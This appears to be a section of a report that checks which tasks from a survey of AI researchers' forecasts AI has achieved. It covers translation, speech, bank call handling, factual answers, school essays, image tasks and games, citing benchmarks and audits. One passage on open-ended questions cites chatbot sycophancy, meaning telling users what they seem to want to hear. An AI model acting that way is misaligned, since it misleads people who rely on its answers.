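The main yearly comparison of machine translation systems takes place at WMT, a conference where professional annotators mark the errors in each system's output. In 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best systems in nine of eleven language pairs. The organisers chose harder texts for 2025 and subtitled their report "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". But WMT doesn't test fluent amateurs, so it can't show directly whether a system matches them.

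AI is still much worse at languages with little text online, even some with millions of speakers. Kanuri, for example, has about 9.7 million speakers, mostly around Lake Chad. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 translate English sentences into Kanuri without any reference material. It scored 14 to 16 on ChrF, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a reference translation. This doesn't count against the survey's task, which only requires translating most popular languages.

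The verdict is **probably met**. Changing it to "met" would require a test in which untrained bilinguals and a current model translate the same contracts, stories, manuals and chat messages across perhaps twenty major languages, and judges compare the translations blind.

### A newly discovered language

In this task the AI gets one document in both English and an unknown language, like the Rosetta Stone, and must translate another text from that language into English as well as a team of human experts would. The language is difficult, but every word of the new text appears in the bilingual document.

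The closest test uses Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with almost no presence on the web. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues compared language models with a human linguist, all using the same reference material on Kalamang to translate. The best model scored 45.8 on ChrF when translating from English into Kalamang, and the linguist scored 57.0. In 2024 Google reported a score of 59.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole grammar book at once.

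Shaw and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4.1 and varied what it received:

| Material given to GPT-4.1 | ChrF |
|---|---|
| None | 17.4 |
| Grammar book | 44.7 |
| Pairs of matching sentences | 56.7 |
| Both | 58.2 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives GPT-4.1's score as 56.6 instead of 58.2. The standard deviation is about 3 points, so neither figure differs clearly from the linguist's score.

The sentence pairs helped far more than the grammar book. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock and colleagues (2024) had already traced almost all of the improvement to the book's translated examples and found no evidence that models used its explanations effectively. That is encouraging for the survey's task, which gives the AI translated text but no explanations.

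The Kalamang test is easier in other ways. According to *Cartridges* (2025), which also uses it, the material includes a complete bilingual word list and a grammar book that covers the language's sounds, word forms and sentence structure. A linguist had already done much of the analysis that an AI with only a bilingual document would have to do itself, such as working out which words correspond and how their endings change the meaning. The test also compared the AI with one linguist, not a team.

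A high ChrF score doesn't guarantee a good translation either. Shaw and colleagues also tested Kanuri with more complicated sentences, a dictionary and a 373-page grammar. Native speakers compared each translation with one by another native speaker, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural. To test the meaning, native speakers translated both versions back into English, and an English speaker chose the one closer to the original. A score of 100 means that the judges chose the translation as often as the native speaker's:

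| Translator and material | Naturalness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, dictionary and grammar | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1, dictionary and sentence pairs | 15 | 29 |
| Linguist, dictionary and grammar | 12 | 27 |

Some of the translations were completely wrong. A sentence advising people to keep away from anyone shouting in public was translated as a remark about someone who investigates where meetings take place. But the linguist did no better than GPT-4.1 overall, given standard deviations of 4 to 7 points. The survey only requires AI to match human experts, so a poor translation could be enough if the experts also translate poorly.

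The task is **untested**, because these results do not show how well a team would do with plenty of time to argue over a single document, and both tests of GPT-4.1 are old by 2026 standards. A fair test could give an AI and several field linguists the same long bilingual text, using a language that linguists have recorded but not yet published. "Probably met" is a reasonable guess, since a model from early 2024 matched one linguist and newer models can spend days on a problem.

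### Speech from subtitled films

The AI must translate speech in a language that is new to it, "given only unlimited films with subtitles in the new language". It may also train on the usual data for other languages. The survey sets no standard of quality, so even a rough translation might count.

The description has two possible meanings. One is that the films are in the new language and have English subtitles. Each line of speech would then come with a translation, and 10,000 films of 90 minutes would supply 15,000 hours of material. Developers already train speech translation systems on recordings paired with translated text, and Meta's SeamlessM4T, from 2023, translates speech from about 100 languages. A leading lab could very likely do this version of the task.

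If the subtitles are also in the new language, the AI can learn how the words sound and how they are spelled, but only the pictures connect them with anything it already knows. A character who points at a door and speaks may be saying "door", "leave" or "who's there?". The AI would have to learn the meanings from a great many such scenes, perhaps helped by patterns the language shares with others.

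No known project has kept a language out of a model's training and then taught it from films alone. The verdict is **untested**.

### Transcribing accented speech in noise

In this task the AI has to transcribe what people with many different accents say in a noisy place, making no more mistakes than a typical human. Typical humans also miss words in a loud pub and struggle with unfamiliar accents.

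Patman and Chodroff tested the noise part of the task in 2024. They compared human listeners with OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, a speech recognition model released in November 2023, on recordings of British English. Whisper did better than the listeners in every condition except realistic pub noise, where the two were about equal. The study didn't test a range of accents, and a system that handles British speakers well may still do badly with Nigerian or Vietnamese ones.

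Whisper also sometimes transcribes words that nobody said, a mistake people rarely make. Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024 that about 1% of its transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences. An average error rate doesn't reflect how serious this is, because one invented sentence in a medical record can do more harm than many misspelt words. The survey has no rule for weighing such errors.

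The task was **probably met**, most likely around the time of the survey. To confirm this, a lab would need to show the same result for many accents in one test, with human listeners hearing the same recordings.

### Reading aloud

For this task, the AI must turn a written passage into a recording that an expert listener can't tell from a voice actor's. Most of the research uses ordinary listeners. In a 2025 *PLOS One* study, Lavan and colleagues played people short clips of real voices, AI copies of real people's voices, and AI voices not based on anyone in particular. Listeners judged 62% of the real voices to be human, compared with 58% of the copies and 41% of the other AI voices.

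The copies came within four points of real speech, but a recording engineer or voice director would listen for different things, such as breaths in the wrong places or stress on the wrong word for the story. Longer passages also give a listener more chances to notice if every sentence has the same intonation. Research on cloned voices and fraud doesn't show whether experts would notice these faults, because it usually tests whether the public can detect a fake.

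The task is still **probably met**. It specifies only "a written passage", so a reading of a few minutes would be enough, and the wording also allows a lab to record hundreds of versions and have a director pick the best. Under a strict interpretation, the verdict is "untested" until someone mixes AI readings with real auditions and gives them to people who cast voice actors.

### Telephone banking

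The AI must serve a bank's callers as well as human operators can, "without annoying customers more than humans". This includes handling one-off requests, such as for a replacement card or an explanation of part of the bank's website.

Hearing and speaking are only part of this job. Suppose a caller has lost a card and wants a new one sent to an address that the bank doesn't have on file. The agent must establish who is calling, recognise that a thief might make the same request, find the bank's rule for such cases, change the right records, and explain any delay to a worried customer. Grace and colleagues compared the forecasts of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those of researchers from the four other venues. The two groups' 50% dates for this task differed by about 1.3 years, compared with under six months for most tasks.

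Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, published two benchmarks in early 2026. In τ-Voice, simulated customers make 278 requests by phone to a shop, an airline or a telephone company. The voice agents completed 31–51% of them in clear audio, and 26–38% with background noise and varied accents. GPT-5 completed 85% when given the same kind of task in writing and time to reason. τ-Banking tests written customer service at an imaginary financial company whose rules are spread across about 700 documents. The best models completed about a quarter of its tasks on the first attempt.

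Models do better with text than with voice in τ-Voice, so a lab could convert the caller's speech to text, let a stronger model work out what to do, and read its answer aloud. But a model that reasons for 20 seconds leaves the caller in silence, which makes it harder to satisfy the clause about annoyance. Speech can't explain the low τ-Banking score, because those requests were written. Human staff make mistakes too, so the bar is well below 100%, but agents that fail three requests in four would be a poor match for trained staff. The models tested are no longer the strongest, and given a year, a lab could train one on a particular bank's rules.

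In 2019 Luo and colleagues described an experiment in which a financial company called more than 6,200 customers to sell them a loan product. A voice program sold as much as proficient staff when customers didn't know it was a machine. When it told them at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. If customers dislike dealing with machines in general, an agent could do everything right and still annoy them more than a person would.

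Newer evidence is more favorable to AI. In 2025, Jabarian and Henkel studied about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs, some of whom had a telephone interview with an AI. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by a person. Given a choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI. About 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. However, bank customers calling about a blocked card may be less patient with an AI than people who want a job.

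In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said that calls were increasing and that managers were having to answer the phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised and admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it needed the jobs.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, claimed in 2024 that its text chat assistant did the work of 700 agents and satisfied customers as well as people did. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service, and the company began hiring people again. It kept the assistant, and by late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents.

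Neither reversal proves that the task is infeasible, just as wide adoption wouldn't prove that it is feasible. Suppose a call costs a bank $6 when a person handles it and $1 when an AI does, and the AI resolves 60 calls in 100 and passes the rest to staff. The bank then pays $340 for 100 calls instead of $600, so it has good reason to use an AI far worse than its staff. Another bank might refuse an AI as good as its staff because the AI's rare mistakes could be expensive, or because a regulator would want to know who was responsible for them. Survey respondents were told to ignore such choices.

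The verdict is **disputed**. Companies claim that AI already serves their customers as well as people do, but public benchmarks suggest otherwise. Klarna's claim is about written chat and comes from the company itself. A reader who trusts the benchmarks more could say "not met". A bank could settle the question by randomly assigning incoming calls to people or an AI, then comparing how many problems stayed solved a week later and how many callers complained. The task isn't late, because its 50% date may be as far off as 2028.

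## Factual questions, school essays and images

Seven of the tasks kept from 2016 involve answering factual questions, writing a school essay or making sense of images. At the time, an "unseen" object really was new to a network, and schools worried about essays that were copied rather than generated by AI.

| Task | 50% date | Verdict | Another reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay | 2028 or earlier, 2nd of the 39 | Probably met | Lenient: met |
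| Answer easily searched factoids | 2028 or earlier, 4th | Probably met | Strict: not met |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2028 or earlier, 8th | Probably met | Strict: untested |
| Group images of unseen objects | 2028 or earlier, 10th | Met before the survey | Strict: probably met |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 2028 or earlier, 12th | Met | Strict: probably met |
| Film a scene from a new angle | By about 2030, 19th | Probably met | Lenient: met |
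| Recognise an object after one picture | By about 2030, 21st | Probably met | Strict: untested |

The dates are again limits taken from the order of the tasks in the chart by Grace and colleagues.

### Easily searched factoids

One task requires an AI to find answers online to any "easily Googleable" factoid question, and to do so better than an expert on the topic with internet access. One of the survey's examples is how many species of lizard live in Great Britain.

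Web pages may give different answers even to that question. Britain has three native lizard species: the common lizard, the sand lizard and the slow worm, which has no legs and looks like a snake. A page that treats slow worms separately may list only two. Introduced wall lizards now breed in southern England, so a page that counts them may list four. An expert would see at once why the counts differ, but an AI that copies the first search result might not.

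Models answer factual questions much more accurately when they can search the web. In 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that its earlier models tended to get wrong. GPT-4o answered 38% correctly from memory, and in March 2025 OpenAI reported 90% for a version that could search the web. When OpenAI had a person with web access answer 1,000 of the questions, 94.4% of the answers matched the key, and about half of the mismatches were due to flawed questions. So the model with search was still slightly less accurate than a careful non-expert, though the questions were more obscure than the survey's.

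OpenAI's later figures are better. In August 2025 it reported that 4.8% of GPT-5's answers to ordinary ChatGPT requests contained a major factual error when the model had access to search and reasoned before answering, compared with 22% for the older o3. Another AI model graded the answers, so these figures are rough.

Independent audits have found much higher error rates, mainly on news. The largest is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 of these broadcasters, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to a companion guide by the EBU and BBC.

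| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Significant issue with sources | 31% |
| Major error of accuracy | 20% |

The first figure comes from ASIS, an association of security professionals. The second and third are from the EBU and BBC report itself, and the last is from Journalism.co.uk's *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*.

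The 45% that made headlines includes true answers that credit the wrong broadcaster, an error that doesn't matter for the survey's task. The 20% figure is closer to what the task requires. Gemini also raised the 45% average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

Some of the mistakes were on simple factual questions. When asked who the Pope was, some assistants named Francis, who had died in April 2025. A search engine would have given the right name, so the assistants had probably answered without searching the web.

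In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools on questions that fit "easily Googleable" almost literally. It gave the tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Pasting any excerpt into Google returned the article in the first three results, but the tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong.

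Neither audit had experts answer the same questions, but a specialist with a web browser seems very unlikely to make a major error in one answer out of five. The audits are also more than a year old, and assistants were already improving. According to ASIS, 37% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant issues, down from 51% in an earlier BBC study.

The verdict depends mostly on the word "any". It can't mean that the AI must beat the expert on every question, because nobody can improve on a correct answer. If an expert gets 970 of 1,000 questions right and an AI gets 990, the AI is clearly better, but it can at best tie on the 970 questions the expert got right.

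"Any" could instead mean that the AI must be better on every type of question. An AI that beats botanists on poisonous plants but gives outdated answers about governments would then fail, as would one that is reliable only in English. On this reading, the audits support "not met", at least until someone repeats them with newer systems. On the most lenient reading, the AI only has to make fewer mistakes than experts across a large mix of questions.

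The task is **probably met** even if every type of question counts. A lab could make its model search every time, compare several pages, check their dates and have a second model look for contradictions. Commercial assistants often skip such steps to save time and money, but neither matters under the survey's definition. Levermore counted the task as achieved by February 2023, which looks too generous given how assistants performed two years later.

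### Questions without one right answer

The open-ended task has the same conditions as the factoid task, but the questions need an explanation. One example is what it means if the lights dim when someone turns on the microwave. Usually the oven is just drawing a lot of current, which briefly lowers the voltage on the circuit. But an answer that stopped there could be dangerous, because if lights dim all over the house, the cause could be a loose connection that is a fire risk.

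Two studies compared AI with experts on questions of this kind:

- Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 medical questions from a public forum where doctors had replied. Health professionals compared the doctors' replies with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and preferred ChatGPT's in 79% of their judgments.
- Asai and colleagues (2024) built OpenScholar, a system that searches scientific papers before it answers. Experts preferred its answers to those that other experts had written 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o. GPT-4o without the search system won only 32% of the time.

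The comparison with doctors doesn't fit the task's wording well, because the doctors were volunteers who wrote short replies and ChatGPT had no web access. OpenScholar fits better because it found its answers by searching and the competing answers came from experts. But its questions were about research and were harder to look up than a question about home insurance. The task is **probably met**. A strict reader could wait for a test in which electricians, insurance brokers and other specialists answer everyday questions with a browser open.

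The third type of question has no definite correct answer. The survey's examples include whether the thylacine, a striped Australian marsupial, is extinct, and how safe it is to see a chiropractor. Here the AI only has to give "good answers". The wording doesn't include "any" or a comparison with experts.

A good answer about the thylacine would mention that the last known animal died in a zoo in 1936 and that none of the many sightings reported since has produced firm proof. It would then say that the species is almost certainly extinct, rather than list both sides without saying which has more support.

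AI has **met** this task, probably before the survey, as Levermore also judged. Anyone can test this by giving a chatbot the survey's own examples. The main weakness is inconsistency. The guide by the EBU and BBC lists over-confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear) among assistants' common faults. If a chatbot tells a worried patient that chiropractors are dangerous and an enthusiastic one that they are safe, at least one of the answers is bad. A reader who thinks "good" requires the same answer for both patients might prefer "probably met".

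### The history essay

The AI must write an essay for a high-school history class that would get a high grade and "pass plagiarism detectors". The survey's example topic is how whaling affected the industrial revolution.

In February 2023 Levermore still counted this task as unmet. The evidence was thin and mostly discouraging. For example, a teacher had judged two of ChatGPT's history essays below average. GPT-4 came out a few weeks later. OpenAI reported that in its own testing the model got the top score in Advanced Placement US History, an exam for American high-school students in which essays make up 40% of the mark.

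The best blind test took place at the University of Reading, where in summer 2023 Scarfe and colleagues submitted GPT-4's answers to real take-home psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students. The markers, who did not know about the test, raised no concerns about 94% of the AI answers. They gave the AI answers grades averaging half a class higher than those of real students, who did better only in a final-year module. Herbold and colleagues (2023) studied writing closer to school level. Teachers in their study rated ChatGPT's argumentative essays above those that students had posted on a website for essay feedback. Many of those students were not native English speakers, so ChatGPT was not being compared with the strongest student writers.

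A plagiarism detector compares an essay with a large collection of existing texts and highlights passages that match. A language model normally composes new sentences, so few passages match. Khalil and Er (2023) ran 50 ChatGPT essays through two such programs, and most came out as largely original.

An AI detector estimates from a text's style how likely it is that a machine wrote it, without looking for a matching original. It can therefore flag an essay that contains no copied sentences and miss a page copied from an old book, which a plagiarism detector would catch. The survey's wording covers only plagiarism detectors, although some school software now checks for both plagiarism and AI writing. If AI detectors also counted, the task would be harder, and the result would depend on which detector the school used. In 2023 Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an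 average of 61% of essays by non-native writers of English.

The task is **probably met** and was very likely feasible before the survey. None of these studies tested all of its conditions together (a history essay, a school class, high grades and a plagiarism check), but a teacher could do so in an afternoon.

### Grouping and recognising new objects

In 2016 an image classifier typically had one output for each class it could recognise, such as "beagle" or "teapot". To add a class, developers had to retrain the network on many labelled pictures. ImageNet, the most widely used collection, had about 1,200 pictures for each of its 1,000 classes, whereas a child can identify a giraffe after seeing one in a book.

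The solution was to train networks to give pictures of similar objects similar lists of numbers, rather than only to name things. When a new object appears, the system can compute its list from one picture and look for other pictures with similar lists, without having to change the network.

**Grouping.** The AI trains on labelled pictures of some classes, then must sort pictures from completely different classes into the right groups. It doesn't need to name the groups. Researchers have run almost exactly this test, with 882 ImageNet classes for training and 30 others for grouping. In 2021 Fini and colleagues reported that their system put about 90% of the new pictures in the right group.

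Their system was given the number of groups, 30, in advance, which the survey's wording neither allows nor forbids. It put 10% of the pictures in the wrong group, but perfection isn't a sensible standard, since Northcutt and colleagues estimated in the same year that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. The task was **met** before the survey. According to Levermore, the median respondent in 2016 gave it a 50% chance of being met within four and a half years, which was almost exactly right.

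For the other task, the AI sees one labelled picture of a new object and must recognise it in real scenes, in a wide variety of settings, as well as a typical human can. In a common test, a system sees one picture from each of five new classes and must choose which class another picture belongs to, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. One of the best systems of 2016 scored a little under 50%, and Hu and colleagues reached 95% in 2022.

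The classes were arguably not new, however, because the network that Hu and colleagues used had first been trained on all of ImageNet without labels, including pictures of the objects in the test. Only the objects' names were missing from that training. For models trained on captioned pictures from the web, the training data usually includes the names too. OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, was trained on 400 million captioned pictures and could identify 76% of ImageNet's test pictures without using any of ImageNet's labelled examples.

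Recognising a platypus, the survey's example, doesn't show that a current model can learn from a single picture, because the model has almost certainly seen thousands of captioned pictures of platypuses. The survey allows training only on labelled pictures of *other* objects. A valid test needs objects that did not exist when the model was trained, such as newly designed toys. Each would be photographed once and then hidden in cluttered kitchens and gardens. People would have to take the same test, because a typical person also struggles to recognise the back of something after seeing only its front.

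The task is **probably met**. Within the survey's rules, a lab could generate millions of artificial objects, place them in realistic scenes and train a model to find each one from a single view. A strict reader could still call the task "untested", because choosing among five classes is much easier than finding a toy in a crowded room.

### Filming a scene from a new angle

For this task, the AI sees a short video of a scene and must build a 3D model good enough to produce a realistic video from a substantially different angle. In the survey's example, the new video follows a very different path through the same house.

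A common method has four steps:

- Find the same points, such as the corner of a table, in many frames, and work out where the camera was for each frame.
- Calculate how far away each point is from how much it moves between frames.
- Fill the space with millions of small coloured blobs, and adjust them until the pictures computed from the original camera positions match the video.
- Move an imaginary camera along the new path and compute what it would see.

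The second step explains why a short video can be a problem. When the camera moves sideways, a point shifts in the picture by

shift = focal length × camera movement ÷ distance

If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves 10 centimetres, a chair 2 metres away shifts by 50 pixels in the image and a wall 10 metres away shifts by 10. A one-pixel measurement error then misplaces the chair by about 4 centimetres and the wall by about a metre. The error hardly shows from the camera's original path, but the wall may look bent or blurred from the side.

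The method fails completely for anything the first video didn't show. If the camera never went behind the sofa, the 3D model has a hole or a smear of stretched colour there. Video models can fill such gaps because they have learned from enormous numbers of videos what the back of a sofa usually looks like. Google's CAT3D, from 2024, generates the missing views, then fits a 3D model to the real and generated images together. World Labs' Marble, released in November 2025, can turn a video into an explorable 3D world. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates an explorable world frame by frame but doesn't build a separate 3D model, so it would not satisfy the task's wording by itself.

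The system has to guess at anything the first video did not show. If the new path enters a bedroom that nobody filmed, the system may add a double bed where the real house has a cot. The survey requires only a "realistic" video, and no human could know what was in the room either. Changing something the first video did show, such as the position of a window, is a more serious error, because the result is no longer the same scene.

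The task is **probably met**. Levermore judged that "Generate video from a photograph" had been achieved by February 2023. This appears to be the same task, but his label describes a different and in some ways easier one, so his verdict adds little evidence. To confirm that AI can do the task, someone could film two paths through each of a hundred houses, give the system one recording from each house, and compare the video it generates of the other path with the real one, using only the parts of the house that both recordings show.

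## Games: results that already existed, and tests that nobody has run

Eight of the 39 tasks are about games, and all eight date from 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go. At the time, labs often used games to measure and advertise their progress. By October 2023, programs had reached about the required level in poker and Atari games, and the leading labs had mostly moved on to language models.

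| Task | 50% date | Verdict | Another reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2028 or earlier, 3rd of the 39 | Probably met | Strict: not met |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2028 or earlier, 5th | Met before the survey | Strict: probably met |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from screen video | 2028 or earlier, 13th | Probably met | Strict: untested |
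| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2028 or earlier, 17th | Untested | Lenient: probably met |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | By about 2030, 22nd | Probably met | Lenient: met before the survey |
| Play a random new game like a novice | By about 2030, 25th | Untested | Lenient: probably met |
| Explain a machine's moves to a layman | Between about 2030 and 2033, 28th | Probably met | Strict: untested |
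| Beat the best Go players with no more practice than they had | Between about 2030 and 2033, 32nd | Untested | Strict: not met |

The limits on the dates come from the order of the tasks in the chart by Grace and colleagues.

### Poker

The AI must play poker "well enough to win the World Series of Poker", a yearly series of tournaments whose main event now attracts about 10,000 players.

In 2019 Noam Brown of Facebook and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University published Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Pluribus worked out a rough strategy for the whole game by playing against copies of itself, then improved on that strategy during each hand by looking a few moves ahead. In the main test it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, all of whom had won at least $1 million at poker. After a statistical correction for lucky cards, it won about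 five big blinds per 100 hands, which is a high rate against such opponents (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets).

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay on the 2016 and 2022 surveys, Alexander reports that all three of his judges thought Pluribus had met the poker task. Pluribus had beaten a former World Series of Poker champion, among others.

Unlike the World Series, the test started every player with 100 big blinds in every hand, whatever had happened in the hand before. In a tournament, losses carry over from hand to hand, the compulsory bets rise, and anyone who runs out of chips is eliminated. Pluribus had no strategy for a player with only ten big blinds left. Its developers could have computed one cheaply, though, since the original took eight days on a single server and would have cost about $150 at cloud prices.

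The task counts as **met** four years before the survey, because its wording sets a level of skill and amateurs have won the main event with less skill. A strict reader could wait for a program that plays whole tournaments. It would be pointless to wait for one to win the main event, because even a player with ten times the average chance would win about once in 1,000 years.

### Atari

Two tasks use games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. The one that sounds harder requires the AI to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games "using no game-specific knowledge".

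In March 2020 DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline in all 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, checked this result against the survey's wording:

- **Professional testers.** For at least 49 of the games, the human baseline came from a professional tester who had practised each game for about two hours. Higher scores are easy to find online, so the tester was no champion, but the task doesn't ask for one.
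- **No game-specific knowledge.** Agent57 didn't seem to use any, though she was unsure how researchers usually understand the phrase.
- **All Atari games.** There are hundreds of games for the console. Researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from 123 suitable ones, so success on them suggests that a lab could manage the others too.

Grace concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible. The random selection is good evidence about the 123 games in the pool, but weaker evidence about the games outside it, some of which need two players. Because the task covers "all" the games, the verdict is only **probably met**, again before the survey. Alexander lists the task as unmet, but he describes it as beating the best human players, which is much harder than beating testers.

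According to a later DeepMind paper, Agent57 took nearly 80 billion frames to pass the baseline in every game, or about 42 years of play at 60 frames a second. The paper's own program did it with 390 million frames, or about 75 days.

In the other Atari task, the AI must outperform human novices on half of the games after only 20 minutes of play, again without knowledge of the particular game.

Researchers usually test how quickly a program learns Atari games by limiting it to 100,000 actions per game. Programs typically act once every four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or about 1 hour 51 minutes of play. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero beat the human baseline in about half of 26 games under this limit, and in 2023 Schwarzer and colleagues reached a similar level with a simpler method.

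These agents had more than five times the practice that the survey allows, but they beat a professional who had practiced for two hours, rather than a novice. It is hard to tell which difference matters more. The 26 games also leave out some of the hardest, such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must do many things correctly before scoring any points.

A lab could train an agent on hundreds of other games first, because the wording only rules out knowledge of the game being tested. An ordinary language model wouldn't qualify, since its training data includes manuals and tips for most Atari games. The task is **untested**, because nobody is known to have compared agents with novices after 20 minutes of play, though "probably met" would be a reasonable guess.

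### Why researchers put past results in the future

The 2016 respondents forecast poker well. According to Alexander, their median date was 2019, the year the poker program Pluribus appeared. But in 2022, three years later, the median answer was 2027. The 2023 respondents still expected poker to take longer than four other tasks, including writing a school essay.

Part of the reason is that the fitted curves all start from zero on the day of the survey. But a respondent who knew about Pluribus could have answered "zero years" or close to it, and Alexander notes that only a few did in 2022. People may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something that had already happened, and read the question as asking for something harder. He tests this idea with five tasks that his judges thought ChatGPT had achieved about three months after the 2022 survey. Nobody could have taken those for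 trick questions, yet the median answers ranged from four to ten years. He suspects that respondents mostly gave whatever delay sounded right for how hard the task seemed.

His explanation fits the numbers, but it depends on judging ChatGPT generously. Some respondents probably also didn't know that the results existed. A researcher who works on medical images has little reason to follow poker programs, and the survey assigned tasks at random rather than by expertise.

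The answers about Atari are consistent with this. Among the tasks that Grace and colleagues compared, the all-Atari version had the largest gap between NeurIPS or ICML authors and other respondents, about 4.5 years. Perhaps one group contained more people who knew about Agent57, though a few unusual answers could also have caused the gap. Either way, the poker and Atari forecasts are better evidence of what researchers had read than of how well they could predict.

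### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build bases and armies in real time and can't see most of what their opponents do. The AI must beat the best human players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen".

DeepMind's AlphaStar came close in 2019. Playing anonymously online, it reached Grandmaster, the highest league, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. It also won most of a few informal games at a fan convention against Serral, one of the best players in the world, who was playing without his own keyboard and mouse. DeepMind did not then arrange a formal match against the strongest professionals.

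AlphaStar also played from a list of the visible units that the game sent it, with the position and health of each, rather than from video of the screen. It never had to find a half-hidden soldier in a crowded battle. A lab could train a second program to produce such a list from video. The game records where every unit is, so it could generate millions of perfectly labeled screen images for the training. Making the combined system fast enough to keep up with the game would mainly take computing power.

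DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar could act, to keep it from winning through inhuman speed, but the survey's task has no such limit. The verdict is **probably met**, though a strict reader could choose "untested" because nobody has shown that a program can beat the best players from video alone.

### Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. The AI must play new levels better than the best human players. The survey cites a contest at the IJCAI conference, in which programs written mostly by small university teams play such levels. The organisers have also held rounds between people and machines, and people kept winning them throughout the 2010s. In 2023, Alexander still considered the task unachieved.

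He treats the Angry Birds forecast as the 2016 respondents' worst mistake. They were 90% sure that AI would have beaten people at the game by then, and no other outcome fell outside their 90% range. In 2022 respondents again expected AI to succeed at Angry Birds before any other task.

The university teams' failures show that Angry Birds is harder than it looks, because a small error in the launch angle can change which block falls first, and with it the rest of the collapse. But they don't show that a large lab would fail. The survey's instructions were to ignore whether a lab would want to do the task, and none of the richest labs is known to have tried this one seriously.

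Angry Birds suits current methods well. Each shot needs only a direction, a strength and sometimes the moment to tap the screen, and the game gives a score at the end of the level. If a lab ran 1,000 copies of the game and took a shot every ten seconds in each, it would collect the results of 8.6 million shots a day. It could use these to train a program on thousands of artificial levels, so that the real levels would be new to the program but similar to ones it had played. The verdict is **probably met**, though someone who gives more weight to the contest's long record could say "not met".

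Poker and Angry Birds therefore turned out differently partly because researchers were more interested in poker. Brown and Sandholm chose it because it involves hidden information, and they solved it in the year respondents had expected. No comparable team worked on Angry Birds, and the labs had even less reason to after 2020, because language models brought in customers in a way that game programs did not.

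### Go with a human amount of practice

The Go task requires an AI to defeat the best Go players while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". The difficulty is the limit on training games, since AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol in 2016.

According to the question, Lee had probably played about 50,000 games in his life, and AlphaGo about 100 million against itself. The figure for Lee is plausible, since five games a day for 27 years comes to about 49,000. At that pace, he would have needed about 55,000 years to play as many games as AlphaGo.

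Later programs learned from far fewer games:

| Player | Training games | Compared with Lee Sedol |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Sedol | 50,000 | 1 |
| AlphaGo (2016) | 100 million | 2,000 times as many |
| AlphaGo Zero after three days (2017) | 4.9 million | 98 times |
| KataGo's main run (2019) | 4.2 million | 84 times |

After those three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. David Wu developed KataGo to reduce the computing power needed for training. It overtook ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that had won all 20 of its games against leading professionals. AlphaGo Zero and KataGo may both have passed the best humans before the end of these runs, so the real multiples could be somewhat lower.

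The number of games fell by a factor of about 24 in three years, and it would have to fall by another factor of 84. That may be harder, because the easy savings probably came first, but hardly anyone is trying to reduce the number further. Self-play games require only computing time, and volunteers have since helped KataGo play tens of millions more.

A lab that wanted to use fewer games could get more training from each one. A 200-move game contains 200 positions, and each has eight versions because the Go board looks the same after rotation or reflection. A program could train on about 80 million positions from 50,000 games. It could also search for much longer before every move, which would let it learn more from each game. Human players also think ahead, and nobody counts the moves they imagine as games. But a program that trained on millions of complete simulated games would be evading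 the limit.

The literal wording allows an easier way around the limit on training games. A new program could train on 50,000 games played by KataGo, and would probably become very strong. But it would also benefit from the millions of games KataGo needed to reach that level, so this shouldn't count. Studying 50,000 games between human professionals seems fair, since Lee studied other people's games as well.

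A program with less practice might also have more weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo by using a weakness that another program had found. He slowly encircled KataGo's stones, which almost any human opponent would have noticed. If a program with hundreds of times Lee's experience can have such a weakness, one with the same experience as Lee could easily have several.

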